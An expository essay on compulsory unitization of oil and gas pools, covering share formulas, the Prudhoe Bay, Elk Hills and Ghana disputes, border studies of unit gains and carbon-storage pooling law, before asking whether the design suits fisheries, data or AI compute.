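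A lease high on the rock may produce well while the oil flows naturally, and a lease lower down may be more useful once the unit injects water, so the owners often agree on a separate formula for each phase. Owners whose shares will rise in the second phase would then like it to start sooner, while those whose shares will fall would like to delay it.

Eighteen of the 19 contracts dealt with this by naming the event that ends the first phase, and the nineteenth may have done so in a missing attachment. Alabama's East Citronelle unit, which is not in the survey, shows how this works. The owners divided the oil by past output until the unit had produced 2.2 million barrels, and after that by the oil in place under each tract. An owner who preferred the second formula could gain nothing by obstructing early production, because that would only have delayed the switch.

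A trigger cannot help with oil and gas zones, because the unit produces from both at once. The owners are also unlikely to have similar holdings in each zone. In the contracts that gave the figures, a company's share differed by an average of 1.04 percentage points between phases and 3.41 points between zones.

To get a single formula, the owners must agree how much gas is worth a barrel of oil. In the 1950s, the owners of the Seeligson field in Texas agreed to multiply each tract's share of the oil by the oil's portion of the field's total value, do the same for gas, and add the two. If oil made up 80 percent of the value, a tract with 10 percent of the oil and 40 percent of the gas would get 16 percent of everything. The engineering committee worked for more than three years with a paid staff, and its members still disagreed about how much gas the field would yield.

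### Prudhoe Bay

The owners of Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, the largest oil field in the United States, tried for eight years to agree on a single formula for dividing revenue and cost, and failed. Drillers found the field in early 1968. Most of the gas lay in a cap above the oil, largely under leases held by Exxon and ARCO, while most of the oil lay under BP's. No pipeline could take the gas to market, so nobody knew whether the gas would ever be sold or would stay underground to push out oil. In 1977 the owners settled on separate shares for the gas cap and the oil.

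The table gives those shares. Its last two columns use invented figures to show what each owner would gain or lose, in millions of dollars and excluding operating costs, if the unit put $100 million of gas back into the rock.

| Owner | Share of oil zone | Share of gas cap | If injection adds $150m of oil | If injection adds $60m of oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 51% | 14% | +62.5 | +16.6 |
| Exxon | 22% | 42% | −9.0 | −28.8 |
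| ARCO | 22% | 42% | −9.0 | −28.8 |
| Small owners | 5% | 2% | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Whole field | 100% | 100% | +50.0 | −40.0 |

BP would favour injection in both cases, and Exxon and ARCO would oppose it in both, so none of the three has a reason to ask which case is true.

The actual dispute was similar. ARCO and Exxon wanted to extract liquids from the gas and send them down the Trans-Alaska Pipeline mixed with the crude oil. BP wanted to turn the gas into a fluid that the unit could inject to recover more oil. The field also had two operators, ARCO in the east and BP in the west. On 9 February 1995, ARCO increased the amount of liquids it put into the pipeline without the others' agreement. BP reduced its own amount to offset the increase, and did the same when ARCO raised its amount again. BP then asked a court to let it take its oil separately, so that ARCO could not use it to carry liquids,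 and asked the state for permission to build another pipeline inside the field for the same purpose.

BP estimated that ARCO's plan would reduce the field's final yield by 60 to 80 million barrels. BP had a strong incentive to estimate high, and the companies publicly disputed the loss, but even half that amount would be a large oil field by American standards. Smith and Libecap also blame the divided shares for the timing of the field's decline. They argue that output began to fall in 1988 because the owners could not agree on who would pay for equipment to handle the growing volume of gas, not because of a shortage of oil.

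Prudhoe Bay is only one field, so it is better evidence of how unequal shares cause waste than of how often they do. Its owners also had more money at stake than almost anyone else, and so more reason to go to court. Smith and Libecap found little sign of lasting conflict in the regulators' records for Texas and Oklahoma, but companies usually settle such disputes in private mediation, which leaves no public record. The 1977 contract was not clearly a mistake, since the owners might otherwise have spent several more years without one.

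### The unit operator

The company with the largest share usually becomes the unit operator. It has the sole right to drill and run the wells, but it does not own the other companies' oil. The Wyoming Supreme Court compared the operator to an agent acting for the other companies.

Contracts specify little about how the operator should do the job, because nobody can plan twenty years of drilling in advance. The usual standard is "best efforts", which is expensive for the other owners to check, so they rely mostly on the operator's own stake. An operator with 40 percent of the unit bears 40 percent of the loss from a bad well.

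The operator's stake is a weaker protection against self-dealing. If an operator with a 40 percent share pays its own subsidiary $1 million too much for a job, it bears $400,000 of the overcharge and gains $600,000 at the other owners' expense. An operator with a 10 percent share would gain $900,000, which is one reason to prefer the largest owner as operator. The risk of self-dealing is also a reason for the accounting rules and supervisory committee that unit contracts normally include. The companies vote on the committee in proportion to their shares, and more important decisions require larger majorities.

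Courts give operators considerable discretion. Many contracts excuse them from liability for anything short of bad faith or gross negligence, and a federal court in Colorado cleared an operator on that basis in 1991. But a federal appeals court held in 1993 that such a clause does not excuse an operator that deliberately breaks a specific promise. In that case, the contract for the Anschutz Ranch East unit required the operator, Amoco, to get the companies' approval before it substantially changed the basic operation of the field. Amoco allegedly cut production to strengthen its position in a dispute with the other companies, and argued that the contract made it liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

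Exxon, which operated the Hawkins field in Texas, sold the unit's oil above the federal price limits of the 1970s and later paid the government more than $2 billion. It sued the other owners for their share of the payment. A court allowed the claim in principle, but not against the royalty owners, who had taken no part in the decision on prices.

An operator can be difficult to remove because it is often the largest voter. Suppose, in the pool with five companies holding 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent, that the largest is the operator and that removal takes 63 percent of the votes. The other four hold only 60 percent, so the operator can keep its position by voting against removal. If the contract excludes its votes, the 25 and 15 percent companies together hold two-thirds of the rest and can remove it.

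Ending a unit raises the same problem. In Kansas, a compulsory order let companies with 65 percent of the working interest decide when to dissolve a 5,800-acre unit. One company, Misco, bought more than 65 percent and kept running six marginal wells long after the water flood failed. Some royalty owners wanted the unit dissolved, but the regulator said it could not act without the consent of the 65 percent. The Kansas Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the regulator could not give the companies that power, since part of its job was to protect the owners who had never agreed to the unit.

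### Recalculating the shares

Redetermination, the later recalculation of shares that many North Sea contracts allow, is rare in units under American state law. Weaver and Asmus explain in *Unitizing Oil and Gas Fields Around the World* that governments owning the oil usually license it in large blocks, so fewer pools lie under several companies' land than in the United States. But these governments have been offering smaller blocks, and more of the newly found pools cross a boundary between licences or even between countries. Companies that unitize such a pool early find it easier to accept a share if they can correct it later.

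Some American owners have used the same idea in an arrangement known as the Benton Plan. The owners form a unit as soon as someone finds oil, and all share in the oil immediately, often in proportion to surface acreage. The formula changes as drilling shows what lies under each tract.

A redetermination has to correct both the oil and the costs. Suppose the three tracts have produced 20 million barrels, worth $50 each, at a cost of $300 million, when new wells show that North's share should have been 25 percent instead of 30. North has received a million barrels too many, worth $50 million, and has paid $15 million too much, so it owes the others $35 million. If the contract corrected only the oil, North would have paid 30 percent of the costs for 25 percent of the revenue, the kind of mismatch that Smith and Libecap warn against.

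Revising the shares can be very expensive, as the teams of specialists and the lawsuits in the North Sea have shown. At the Elk Hills field in California, for example, the federal government and Standard Oil of California, later Chevron, shared production under a 1942 contract. A committee of engineers could revise the shares, back to the first barrel, if it was unanimous, and otherwise the Secretary of Energy decided. The committee agreed on revisions to one oil zone in 1949 and 1957, which left Chevron with 29.9881 percent. In 1995 Chevron asked for 35.0619 percent. The Department of Energy responded with evidence that the government's share should be larger, and an independent adviser recommended 34.2214 percent for Chevron. For every 100 million barrels the zone had produced since 1942, the adviser's figure would have moved 4.2 million from the government to the company. Congress, which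 had decided to sell the government's interest, ordered the department to settle the dispute within eight months. The department missed the deadline and asked for another technical report, and Chevron sued.

An owner who expects shares to be recalculated has a reason to press for new wells on its own tract, where they might prove more oil, and to resist them on a neighbour's. Fixed shares remove that motive, and Weaver and Asmus report a trend towards contracts without redetermination.

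Even fixed shares can need revising if the unit discovers more oil or gas. In 1942, companies in Louisiana's Erath field agreed to divide production by rock volume, and they last adjusted the shares in 1944. About twelve years later, drillers found a deeper productive layer. Two lower courts kept the old shares for the original layer and set separate ones for the new layer. In 1963 the Louisiana Supreme Court combined the two layers and ordered a single new calculation.

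## What units have achieved and where they have failed

The gain from a unit is always an estimate, because nobody can produce the same pool both with and without one. The early estimates came from engineers. In June 1957 the *Oil and Gas Journal* reported recovery of 44 percent in full units and 39 percent in partial ones. For a field holding 100 million barrels, the difference is 5 million barrels, which Libecap and Wiggins valued at over $15 million in 1957 prices. The difference may partly reflect the pools themselves, since owners agree more easily over simple, uniform rock, which tends to yield well anyway. In December 1964 the same journal reported a forecast that a unit would add 130 million barrels at the Fairway field in Texas.

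Savings on wells are easier to count. Libecap and Wiggins estimated that the Slaughter field's 427 boundary wells cost $156 million. They used a company's maps from August 1967 and its files, which recorded a cost of about $360,000 per well. The field covers 71,000 acres, and some of its units were as small as 80 acres, so the units had long boundaries to protect.

### Wells on either side of a state line

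Balthrop and Schnier (2016), in *A regression discontinuity approach*, measured the gain by comparing wells in similar rock under different laws, along the border between Oklahoma and the Texas panhandle. They found that an Oklahoma well produced on average 3,361 more barrels of oil over its life than a Texas one.

The border follows the latitude of 36.5 degrees, which politicians chose in the Missouri Compromise of 1820, long before anyone found oil there. The rock does not change at the border, so a jump in output there probably comes from something people changed, such as the law. The researcher fits a separate trend to the wells on each side, extends both trends to the border, and measures the gap between them.

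An earlier version of the study, which Balthrop described in the 2012 dissertation, used monthly output from 1980 to 2009 for wells within five miles of the Oklahoma-Texas border. About 15 percent of the Oklahoma wells were in units, rising to 36 percent within half a mile of the border. None of the Texas wells were in units.

In their first two years, Texas wells produced more gas than Oklahoma wells in all six of Balthrop's main estimates, though only two of the gaps were statistically significant. Oil output in those years was about the same. Over their lifetimes, the Oklahoma wells produced much more oil and ran for about five years longer. This fits the physics of a gas-driven pool, where losing gas early leaves less pressure to move the oil later.

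Balthrop also checked whether wells on the two sides of the border were comparable. Neither depth nor east–west position jumped clearly at the border, for young or exhausted wells. Balthrop then tested two invented borders, one inside each state, where no law changes. Of the 64 estimates at these borders, two were significant at the 95 percent level, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance.

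The comparison is weaker for the full sample, which includes wells of every age. In that sample, the Oklahoma wells were several hundred feet shallower and had not yielded more oil. The gain appears only among wells that had finished producing, so the result depends on 1,078 wells. This may be because slower production takes decades to increase a well's total yield.

### Why 150 percent and 3,361 barrels are the same result

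The dissertation's abstract reports a gain of 150 percent, which does not seem to match the later figure. Balthrop estimated that a Texas well at the border yields 1,026 barrels over its life, and 150 percent of that is only about 1,540.

The mismatch comes from logarithms. Balthrop's main estimate, 1.453, is the gap between the natural logarithms of the two states' output. When such a gap is small, it is close to a percentage, so 0.05 means about 5 percent. A large gap has to be converted. The number *e* raised to the power 1.453 is about 4.28, so the Oklahoma well yields 4.28 times as much as the Texas well:

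1,026 × 4.276 ≈ 4,387 barrels, and 4,387 − 1,026 = 3,361.

The gain is therefore about 328 percent. The dissertation treats the unconverted logarithms, which are near 1.5 in its main estimates, as percentages.

The estimate is also imprecise. Balthrop's six versions differ in how they fit the trends and how far their samples extend from the border. All six show a gain for Oklahoma, but they range from 0.89 to 1.92 in logs, or gains of 144 to 582 percent. Only two are more than twice their standard error.

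The gain is not large in money either. Balthrop valued it at about $302,400 per well at $90 a barrel, before tax and without discounting future revenue. More than four-fifths of the wells were classed as gas wells, so oil was mostly a secondary product. Total revenue from oil and gas over a well's life did not differ significantly between the states. Balthrop suspects that Texas operators drilled and pumped hardest when prices were high, which would have offset some of the lost oil.

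### Two legal systems at one border

Unitization is only one of the things that change at the line.

| | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Wells in units, within half a mile of the border | 36% | None |
| State charge on oil production | 7% | 4.6% |
| State charge on gas production | 7% | 7.5% |
| Distance a well must keep from the lease line | 330 feet on a standard 40-acre lease | 467 feet |
| Statewide forced pooling | By 1941 | From 1965 |
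| Wells within two miles of the border | 1,104 | 658 |
| Oil production records | By well | By lease |

The last row concerns a measurement problem. Texas reports oil by lease, so Balthrop had to divide each lease's output by its number of active wells, while Oklahoma's figures are for single wells. Any error from that division would appear at the state border, exactly where the study looks for a jump.

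Balthrop argues that the result understates what units achieve, because Oklahoma's wells stand closer together. Each drains less rock and should yield less. That addresses one difference between the states, but the small number of units suggests that the result overstates their effect. If units caused the whole gain and 36 percent of the Oklahoma wells were in them, each of those wells would have had to yield about 9,300 extra barrels, nine times what a Texas well produced in its life. Oklahoma's pooling and spacing rules probably caused part of the gain. The published paper is more careful than the dissertation on this point, and Balthrop and Schnier describe what they measured as the effect of the "regulatory difference between the two states".

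### Rival neighbours at Slaughter

Balthrop's other test is confined to the Slaughter field, where Texas law covers every lease. Some neighbouring leases there share an operator, and others have rival operators. When a neighbour pumps harder, the pressure falls, and an owner who does nothing should get less oil. If the owner pumps harder in response, output on both leases rises together.

Balthrop estimated how closely a lease's monthly output followed its neighbours', giving nearer leases more weight and separating rivals from neighbours under the same operator. In the fullest version, which adjusts for lasting differences between leases and for water and gas injected nearby, a lease produced more oil when neighbouring rivals did, but showed no clear response to neighbours under the same operator. This is what theory predicts if operators race their rivals for the same oil.

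The finding depends heavily on the adjustment for injection. Without it, output moved together among leases with the same operator but not among rivals. Balthrop attributes this to companies coordinating injection across their own leases, which would raise output on those leases together without any race. That is plausible, but two other results fit the theory poorly. For gas, the estimate for neighbours under the same operator was larger than the one for rivals, though too imprecise to tell much. When Balthrop sorted neighbouring wells by age, the youngest quarter showed a stronger link between leases with the same operator than between rivals, even for oil. A race should be most intense around young wells, where the pressure is still high. The Slaughter results therefore give the theory only weak support.

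### When the unit itself wastes money

*Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* (Mohan and Goorha, 2011) shows with a theoretical comparison that a unit need not be worth more than a race to extract the oil. Economists usually assume that it is, and that owners fail to form one only because bargaining is hard. But a unit contract leaves many decisions for later, and if too many parties can refuse, a good project may never happen. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons, the reverse of the overuse that follows when nobody can refuse.

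Suppose five companies with equal shares run a unit, and injecting gas would cost $50 million and bring up $80 million of oil. Each would gain $6 million. But if the contract requires all five to approve, each may demand an extra $10 million for its signature. Those demands total $50 million, more than the $30 million the project would earn, so the oil stays in the ground. Majority voting takes the veto away from small companies, though the largest may keep theirs.

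A unit is still the better choice if its disputes waste less value than the race would. In the two-lease example, the race destroys $230 million of a possible $460 million, so disputes would have to waste more than half the pool's value for the partners to do better apart. If the race would destroy only a tenth of the value, much smaller losses from disputes would make the unit the worse choice.

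Mohan and Goorha offer this as a reason why firms hesitate to join units. In Wiggins and Libecap's explanation, a firm refuses because it thinks its share is too small, but here a firm may think its share is fair and still expect the unit to work badly. The model cannot show how often that happens, and the border study is not detailed enough to distinguish well-run units from badly run ones.

### Oil and gas under different owners

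Fields that hold both oil and gas are a harder case because the owners may disagree about what to do with the gas, as they did at Prudhoe Bay. Smith and Libecap show that for every unit plan in such a field, some other arrangement may leave at least one owner better off and none worse off. The owners might do better by staying as they were or by making a looser deal, such as the owner of the oil paying the owner of the gas to wait ten years before selling.

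If Smith and Libecap are right about a field, a compulsory order there imposes a unit that is bound to harm someone, whichever formula the regulator picks. The usual view is that an order spares the owners a costly negotiation that would have ended in a unit anyway. The findings that American statutes require would not reveal the harm, because they concern only the pool as a whole. So when an owner in a mixed field refuses to join, the regulator can't assume that the owner is only holding out for more money. Like Mohan and Goorha's result, this one shows what can happen, not how often it does.

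### Shale

The physical case for a unit is weakest in shale. The pores in shale are so small and poorly connected that oil and gas hardly move until a company fractures the rock. After that, a well draws mainly on the fractured rock around it. It may take some gas from a strip across the boundary, as the plaintiffs in *Briggs* complained, but it will not drain a farm a mile away.

States order units over shale anyway, mainly so that companies can lay out long horizontal wells. Kramer gives an example based on a real development pattern in Ohio. A company wants to drill four wells, each about a mile long, under slightly less than 600 acres with more than 100 owners. Some owners refuse to sign, and their tracts are scattered through the area. Because wells must stay 500 feet from the lease lines, the company can drill only one of the four without a unit order.

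A unit removes the internal lines, so the other three wells can be drilled. A single drilling site also disturbs less land than several would. Dividing revenue is simpler than in an ordinary pool because shale is fairly uniform over large areas, so owners can share by acreage. This avoids most of the arguments over rock volume and past output that delay other units.

But the justification for binding owners who refuse is different in shale. In an ordinary pool, a refusing owner can drain the neighbours' oil or lose oil to them. In shale, a refusing owner takes nobody's oil and keeps nearly all their own, but can block a long well, as a landowner can block a road. Kramer argues that an order still prevents waste, because the oil would otherwise stay in the ground, and that it protects the refusing owners because its terms must be "just and reasonable". That is a case for development, so it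 carries less weight with an owner who wants no drilling. Kramer does not expect units to cover whole formations such as the Marcellus or the Eagle Ford, and says the orders are no panacea.

### Ghana's order without a proven pool

The Ohio company at least knew what rock it was dealing with, but Ghana's government ordered two offshore fields into one unit before anyone had established that they were connected.

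*That the Two Shall not Become One* (Stephens, 2025) describes how the dispute began. In November 2019 Springfield, then the only Ghanaian company active in oil exploration and production, made a discovery with its Afina-1 well. It told the energy minister that the oil lay in the same reservoir as Sankofa, a neighbouring field that Italy's Eni and its partner Vitol were already producing, and asked for a unit. Eni and Vitol replied that Springfield had not made its case.

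In April 2020 the minister directed the companies to combine the fields. According to Graphic Online's *Eni, Vitol committed to OCTP project*, nobody had yet appraised or tested Afina. Appraisal and testing show how large a find is and how its oil flows. They also help to show whether two fields share one pool, because production from a shared pool should in time lower the pressure across all of it.

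Waiting for tests also put Springfield at risk, because Eni and Vitol were draining its oil every month if the fields were connected. In June 2021 a Ghanaian commercial court ordered that 30 percent of Sankofa's revenue be held in escrow until the dispute was over. Eni and Vitol lost their appeal a month later, as Natural Gas World's *Springfield wins Ghana gas field case* reported. Springfield Group's *Ghana court rules against Eni in Springfield dispute* put the sum at about $40 million a month. An escrow suits an unproven claim better than a unit does because a court can return the money, but this one still kept Eni and Vitol from using nearly half a billion dollars a year.

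In August 2021 Eni and Vitol took Ghana and its state oil company to international arbitration. In its *Final Award*, dated 8 July 2024, the tribunal declared that Ghana had breached its petroleum agreement with the two companies, according to Starr FM's *Ghana breached petroleum agreement in Eni & Vitol case* (2024).

According to a summary by Ghana's Attorney-General's Department, which The Law Platform published, the tribunal's main findings were that the directives were wrongful "in the circumstances in which they were issued", that Ghana had been wrong to impose the unit's terms, and that the initial division between the tracts was arbitrary. The summary is probably reliable on these findings, since the government had good reason to play them down.

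The tribunal awarded no damages to Eni and Vitol, which had first claimed $7 billion and later cut the claim to about $915 million. It dismissed every claim against the state oil company, MyJoyOnline reported, and refused to order Ghana to tell its own courts that the directives had broken the agreement. Ghana had to pay the companies €189,900 towards the cost of the arbitration, and both sides declared victory.

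The wording about circumstances could still allow a unit on better evidence. The experts in *Palmer* also disagreed about whether oil could cross the faults in the sandstone, but they did so at a hearing before a regulator, who had to decide that there was one pool before ordering the unit.

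## The argument for using the design on other resources

Ghana's government ordered a unit before anyone had shown that the two fields formed one pool. Engineers and legislatures settled most of the case for compulsory units in oil decades ago, but anyone who wants one for another resource has to show that the resource forms one pool, and a good deal more. An authority has good reason to order a unit if all seven premises of the argument hold, but if one fails, a milder measure is usually better.

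| Premise | What oil supplies | Evidence that would show it false elsewhere | Milder tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many users draw on one stock and nobody can easily keep them out | Oil flows under property lines, and an owner can protect it only by lifting it | A supplier can meter use and cut off anyone who doesn't pay | Ordinary sale or lease |
| 2. What one takes, the others lose | Nobody else can lift the same barrel | A new user leaves everyone else's yield unchanged | Open access, or a licence fee |
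| 3. Racing lowers the total value | Fast pumping strands oil, and surplus wells waste money | Total output and cost stay the same however fast people take | A payment from winners to losers |
| 4. Private bargaining fails | When Texas required every owner to consent, fieldwide units produced only a fifth of its oil | The users reach an agreement and keep it | Courts that enforce the agreement, with protection from antitrust suits |
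| 5. Someone can estimate each party's fair share | Well tests, rock samples and production records | Experts with the same data disagree by more than the unit would gain | One rule for everybody, such as well spacing |
| 6. One operator does less harm than the race | One pool is a small part of the oil market, so its operator can't set the price | The operator would control the whole market, or disputes would cost more than the race | Quotas that leave rivals in business |
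| 7. One authority has power over the whole pool | Most onshore pools lie within one state | Users can keep drawing from outside the authority's reach, or the law forbids the order | A treaty, or compulsory purchase |

If users share a stock, take from one another and waste value by racing, someone ought to limit the race. Forcing objectors to accept the limit is justified only if bargaining has also failed. Even then, a unit is the right remedy only if someone can set the shares, the operator does little harm, and the order binds everyone who draws on the stock.

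The less value the race destroys, the more accurate the shares must be. In the two-lease example, each owner makes $115 million from the race and a unit is worth $460 million, so an owner gains from any share above 25 percent. An owner who deserved half but received 30 percent would have a fair complaint, but would still make $23 million more than in the race. If the race destroyed only a tenth of the value, each owner would make $207 million without a unit, and would lose from any share below 45 percent.

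The premise about the operator is easy to satisfy, because many arrangements are better than a destructive race. In the two-lease example, a well-enforced acreage quota leaves each owner with $230 million, the same as a unit would. Real oil pools also need someone to manage the rock as a whole. The case for a single operator of any other resource depends on whether the operator would have anything to manage besides how much each user takes.

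### Why a fishery can do without an operator

A fishery is also a common-pool resource, and racing to catch fish damages it, because overfishing reduces later catches. But fish breed, so a fishery can recover if people fish less.

Unlike an oil pool, a depleted fishing ground can recover if a regulator limits how much is taken. Suppose a fishing ground can support 100,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of S tonnes grows each year by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100,000). Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and when the water is crowded, and it peaks at 10,000 tonnes a year when the stock is 50,000. If fishing has reduced the stock to 20,000 tonnes, it grows by only 6,400 tonnes a year. If a regulator then limits the catch to 5,000 tonnes a year, the stock will pass 50,000 within ten years, after which the boats can take close to 10,000 tonnes every year.

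When only the total catch is limited, each boat still has a reason to hurry, because other boats will catch whatever it doesn't. In Alaska's halibut fishery, the season had shrunk to a few days a year before regulators introduced individual quotas in 1995. An owner with a quota can fish when the weather and price are good, and gains nothing from a second boat. These quotas serve the same purpose as acreage quotas in an oil field. A single operator would add little, because the stock's growth depends mainly on how many fish remain, not on which boat caught the rest. It would also end competition among the boats.

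### Carbon dioxide storage

Underground carbon dioxide storage is a more direct test of the design, because legislatures copied their storage laws from oil law. A company captures the gas from a factory or power plant, compresses it, and injects it into deep porous rock beneath a layer that seals it in. The gas spreads, and the pressure rises over an even wider area, so the company needs rights to the pore space, the small gaps in the rock, under many properties. Lewis (2024), in *Pore Space Unitization for Geologic Sequestration of Carbon Dioxide*, describes two Wyoming projects, one covering more than 50,000 acres and the other more than 200,000.

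At least 18 states have laws for combining pore space, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Carbon Capture Pooling Statutes After North Dakota Rulings* (2026). Most require the company to get consent from a large majority before the state binds the rest. Lewis gives thresholds of 70 percent for Utah and Indiana, 75 percent for West Virginia and 80 percent for Wyoming. Wyoming accepts 75 percent if at least nine months of good-faith talks have failed. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 73* (2025) raised that state's threshold from 75 to 85 percent.

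States also differ in how they measure owners' shares. Louisiana counts surface acreage, while the *Wyoming Administrative Code* counts storage capacity. An owner with 20 percent of the land and 5 percent of the capacity could block a unit alone in Louisiana but not in Wyoming. The California Natural Resources Agency's *Draft Framework for Governing Agreements Pertaining to Carbon Sequestration* (2026) proposes a threshold of 75 percent by capacity. It offers acreage as an alternative because landowners can check an acreage figure but usually can't check the company's model of the rock.

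Storage meets some of the premises. Space that one company fills is closed to others, and acreage or modelled capacity gives a workable basis for shares. But landowners aren't racing, because an owner who does nothing still has the pore space, unlike an oil owner, who may lose the oil. Lewis and Righetti argue in *Contracting the Void* that landowners may put off leasing until the market develops. Waiting carries some risk, because the company must monitor a site for decades after injection ends, which makes a second project in the same rock unlikely. Still, the main problem is assembling a large site from many owners, as it is for long wells in shale. The California agency gives this as its reason for unitization, warning that holdouts could stop a project or demand a windfall.

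Some states copied oil terms that fit storage poorly. In Utah, an owner who did not consent is paid only after the consenting owners have recovered that owner's full share of construction and operating costs. This rule makes sense for an oil company that declined to help pay for a well. But Lewis quotes an earlier study that likened storage to waste disposal, where the operator would normally bear the costs.

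### The North Dakota rulings

North Dakota law let the state's Industrial Commission add the remaining owners' pore space to a project once at least 60 percent of the affected landowners had agreed, according to News From The States. A North Dakota District Court judge struck down that power on 2 December 2025 in *Northwest Landowners Association v. State of North Dakota*.

The judge began with the state supreme court's 2022 decision that landowners have a protected property interest in their pore space. In *Loretto*, a 1982 case about cable television equipment on a rooftop, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation authorised by the government is a taking, however small or useful to the public. The state therefore had to provide just compensation. North Dakota's constitution requires payment before the taking and lets the owner insist that a jury set the amount. The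 storage law required only a finding that owners "are or will be equitably compensated". It also transferred the storage site to the state, without payment, once the project was complete.

The state relied on correlative rights, the doctrine that courts had used to uphold oil units. The judge replied that an oil unit helps owners recover a resource that is already under their land, while a storage unit makes them accept carbon from somewhere else. If the doctrine covered that, he saw nothing to stop the state from creating units for garbage, nuclear waste or flood water. The state also cited a 1961 case in which North Dakota's supreme court had allowed water injection into an oil unit. But that water was meant to bring up more oil, so the case fits the judge's distinction.

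A second district court reached the same result in March 2026, in *Swenson Living Trust*. The state has appealed both rulings. In the first appeal, the law's defenders compare deep storage with overhead flights, which the U.S. Supreme Court treats as a taking only if they interfere directly with the use of the land. Arnold & Porter notes that neither trial court considered whether gas so far underground interferes with anything. This is the appeal's best point, but the briefs contain no defense of the way the law compensates owners. If the state's supreme court agrees that storage is a taking, the law will probably be struck down.

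The dispute has already changed the plans of Summit Carbon Solutions, which wanted to store carbon dioxide from ethanol plants in five states. It now plans to send the gas to Wyoming. According to the North Dakota Monitor's *Summit forfeits two CO2 storage permits in North Dakota, continues legal fight* (2026), a court voided the company's permits for three storage areas, and in August 2026 Summit gave up two of them. It is still fighting for the third, where it has secured about 98 percent of the rights. Voluntary leasing can evidently secure nearly all the rights in an area, though Summit still thinks the rest are worth a court case.

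The rulings bind only North Dakota, and the appeals may overturn them, but the judge's distinction matches the gap in the argument's premises. Oil owners had no secure title to a barrel underground, so a state could adjust their chances of recovering oil without buying anything from them. Pore space and AI chips, however, already belong to someone. When a company lacks a piece of land it needs and nobody is racing to extract a shared resource, compulsory purchase is the closer model, because it makes the company pay for what it takes.

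Louisiana used compulsory purchase for carbon storage from 2009 until 2024, when it adopted units modelled on its oil law. The new law restores the old procedure if a court finds the units unconstitutional, and a pending lawsuit challenges both procedures. Legislators have also proposed restricting storage itself. Liskow & Lewis' *The 2026 Liskow CCS Legislative Update* (2026) counts more than 40 bills relating to carbon storage in this year's session. By late April only one had received a hearing. That bill, which would have ended compulsory purchase for storage and its pipelines, failed by 7 votes to 12.

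### Scholz's objection

Comparisons between oil and data have a poor reputation, partly because they began as slogans. In *Big Data Is Not Big Oil*, Scholz traces the phrase "Big Data is the new oil" to the data scientist Clive Humby, who said in 2006 that data, like oil, had to be "broken down" to be useful. Executives repeated the phrase to show that data was valuable, and regulators later began using it too.

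Scholz argues that comparing data to oil is illogical, because two things aren't alike just because both are important to an economy. Oil is finite, while people produce more data every year. Two companies can use the same database at once, which they can't do with a barrel of oil. One tonne of crude can usually replace another of the same grade, but Medicare records from Florida can't replace rainfall records from Iowa. Data also comes from identifiable businesses and is often about living people.

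Scholz also argues that the comparison is dangerous as a legal analogy, because a legal analogy has to produce rules that work, and a bad one can steer people towards the wrong rules before they have examined it. In an experiment that Scholz cites, people who read about crime as a disease were more open to curing its causes, while those who read about it as a beast were more open to punishment. The oil comparison treats data as something companies find in the ground, which hides the question of how they got it and puts the people concerned, in Scholz's words, "in the position of long-dead dinosaurs and plants".

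These are good objections to the slogan. But an argument for unitization need not rest on the slogan, because anyone can test the argument one feature at a time. The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar in the Indiana gas case when it limited the old comparison between oil and wild animals by pointing to a relevant difference.

Many companies can use the same data at once, and of the differences Scholz lists between data and oil, this one most weakens the case for a unit, because a unit is a remedy for users who take from one another. The growing supply of data also weakens the argument that companies are racing for it. The variety of data makes fair shares harder to set, since oil owners accept a percentage of the output partly because one barrel is as good as another. But traceability helps the case, because Scholz thinks the source of data can be identified with reasonable certainty,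 and engineers cannot do that for the oil in a running unit.

The link to living people matters for a different reason, which is that none of the seven premises covers it. A unit divides money among owners, but a person whose medical records are in a dataset may object to its use at any price. The premises therefore cannot settle every question about data, even if all of them hold. A landowner who wants no drilling at all raises a weaker version of this problem for oil.

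### AI resources as commons

Some researchers start from Ostrom's work on shared resources instead of from oil. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a taxonomy of institutions that hold AI resources in common, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded computing centres. It classifies them by which of five kinds of resource they pool: data, compute, models, energy, and "knowledge and evaluation", which includes the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress.

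It also classifies them by function, using eight features that Ostrom found in irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, pastures and forests that their users had governed for a long time. The users define who belongs to the group and what they share, fit their rules to local conditions, and let members help change the rules. They monitor use, punish violations in proportion to their seriousness, and settle disputes at low cost. Governments respect their right to organise, and in large systems smaller groups work within bigger ones.

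A grid of five resources and eight functions has forty cells, and each institution covers some of them. A public computing centre is usually strong on monitoring but gives its users little say over the rules. An oil unit would score well on boundaries, monitoring and voting by the companies, but poorly on giving royalty owners a say in operations.

Garrido-Merchán defines a commons as a resource whose community makes its own rules, as opposed to one under private control or state command. Compulsory unitization only partly fits this definition, because most of the owners approve the plan but the state imposes it on the rest.

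The taxonomy also uses a looser test than the argument for a unit does. Garrido-Merchán counts a resource as a commons if careless use or neglect can degrade it in some way that matters for governance, and concludes that all five kinds qualify. Because all five pass, the test can't show which of them, if any, needs a unit. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but someone still has to clean it, document it and pay for the servers, and that work can fall short. That risk is a sound reason to share the cost of upkeep, but not to put every user under one operator, since copying doesn't deplete the dataset.

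Compute is the resource closest to oil in rivalry, since two developers can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Garrido-Merchán calls it the most clearly rival of the resources, except perhaps energy, but also notes that it is easy to measure and withhold.

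## AI compute as a shared pool

Rivalry alone does not justify a unit. With oil, neighbours can also reach the resource without the owner's permission. Whether chips have that problem depends on who owns them.

### Private clusters

Companies train leading AI models on large clusters of connected chips, and the company that owns a cluster decides who can use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this excludability among four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. The other three are that large clusters are easy to detect, their capacity is easy to measure, and a few firms control key steps in making the chips.

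These properties help a government that wants to regulate chips, but they remove the reason for unitizing them. A rival that runs its cluster day and night doesn't reduce the capacity of anyone else's chips. An owner can leave a chip idle and still keep it, whereas an oil owner under the rule of capture has to pump a barrel to be sure of keeping it. A developer that wants another company's chips has to rent or buy them at a price the owner accepts.

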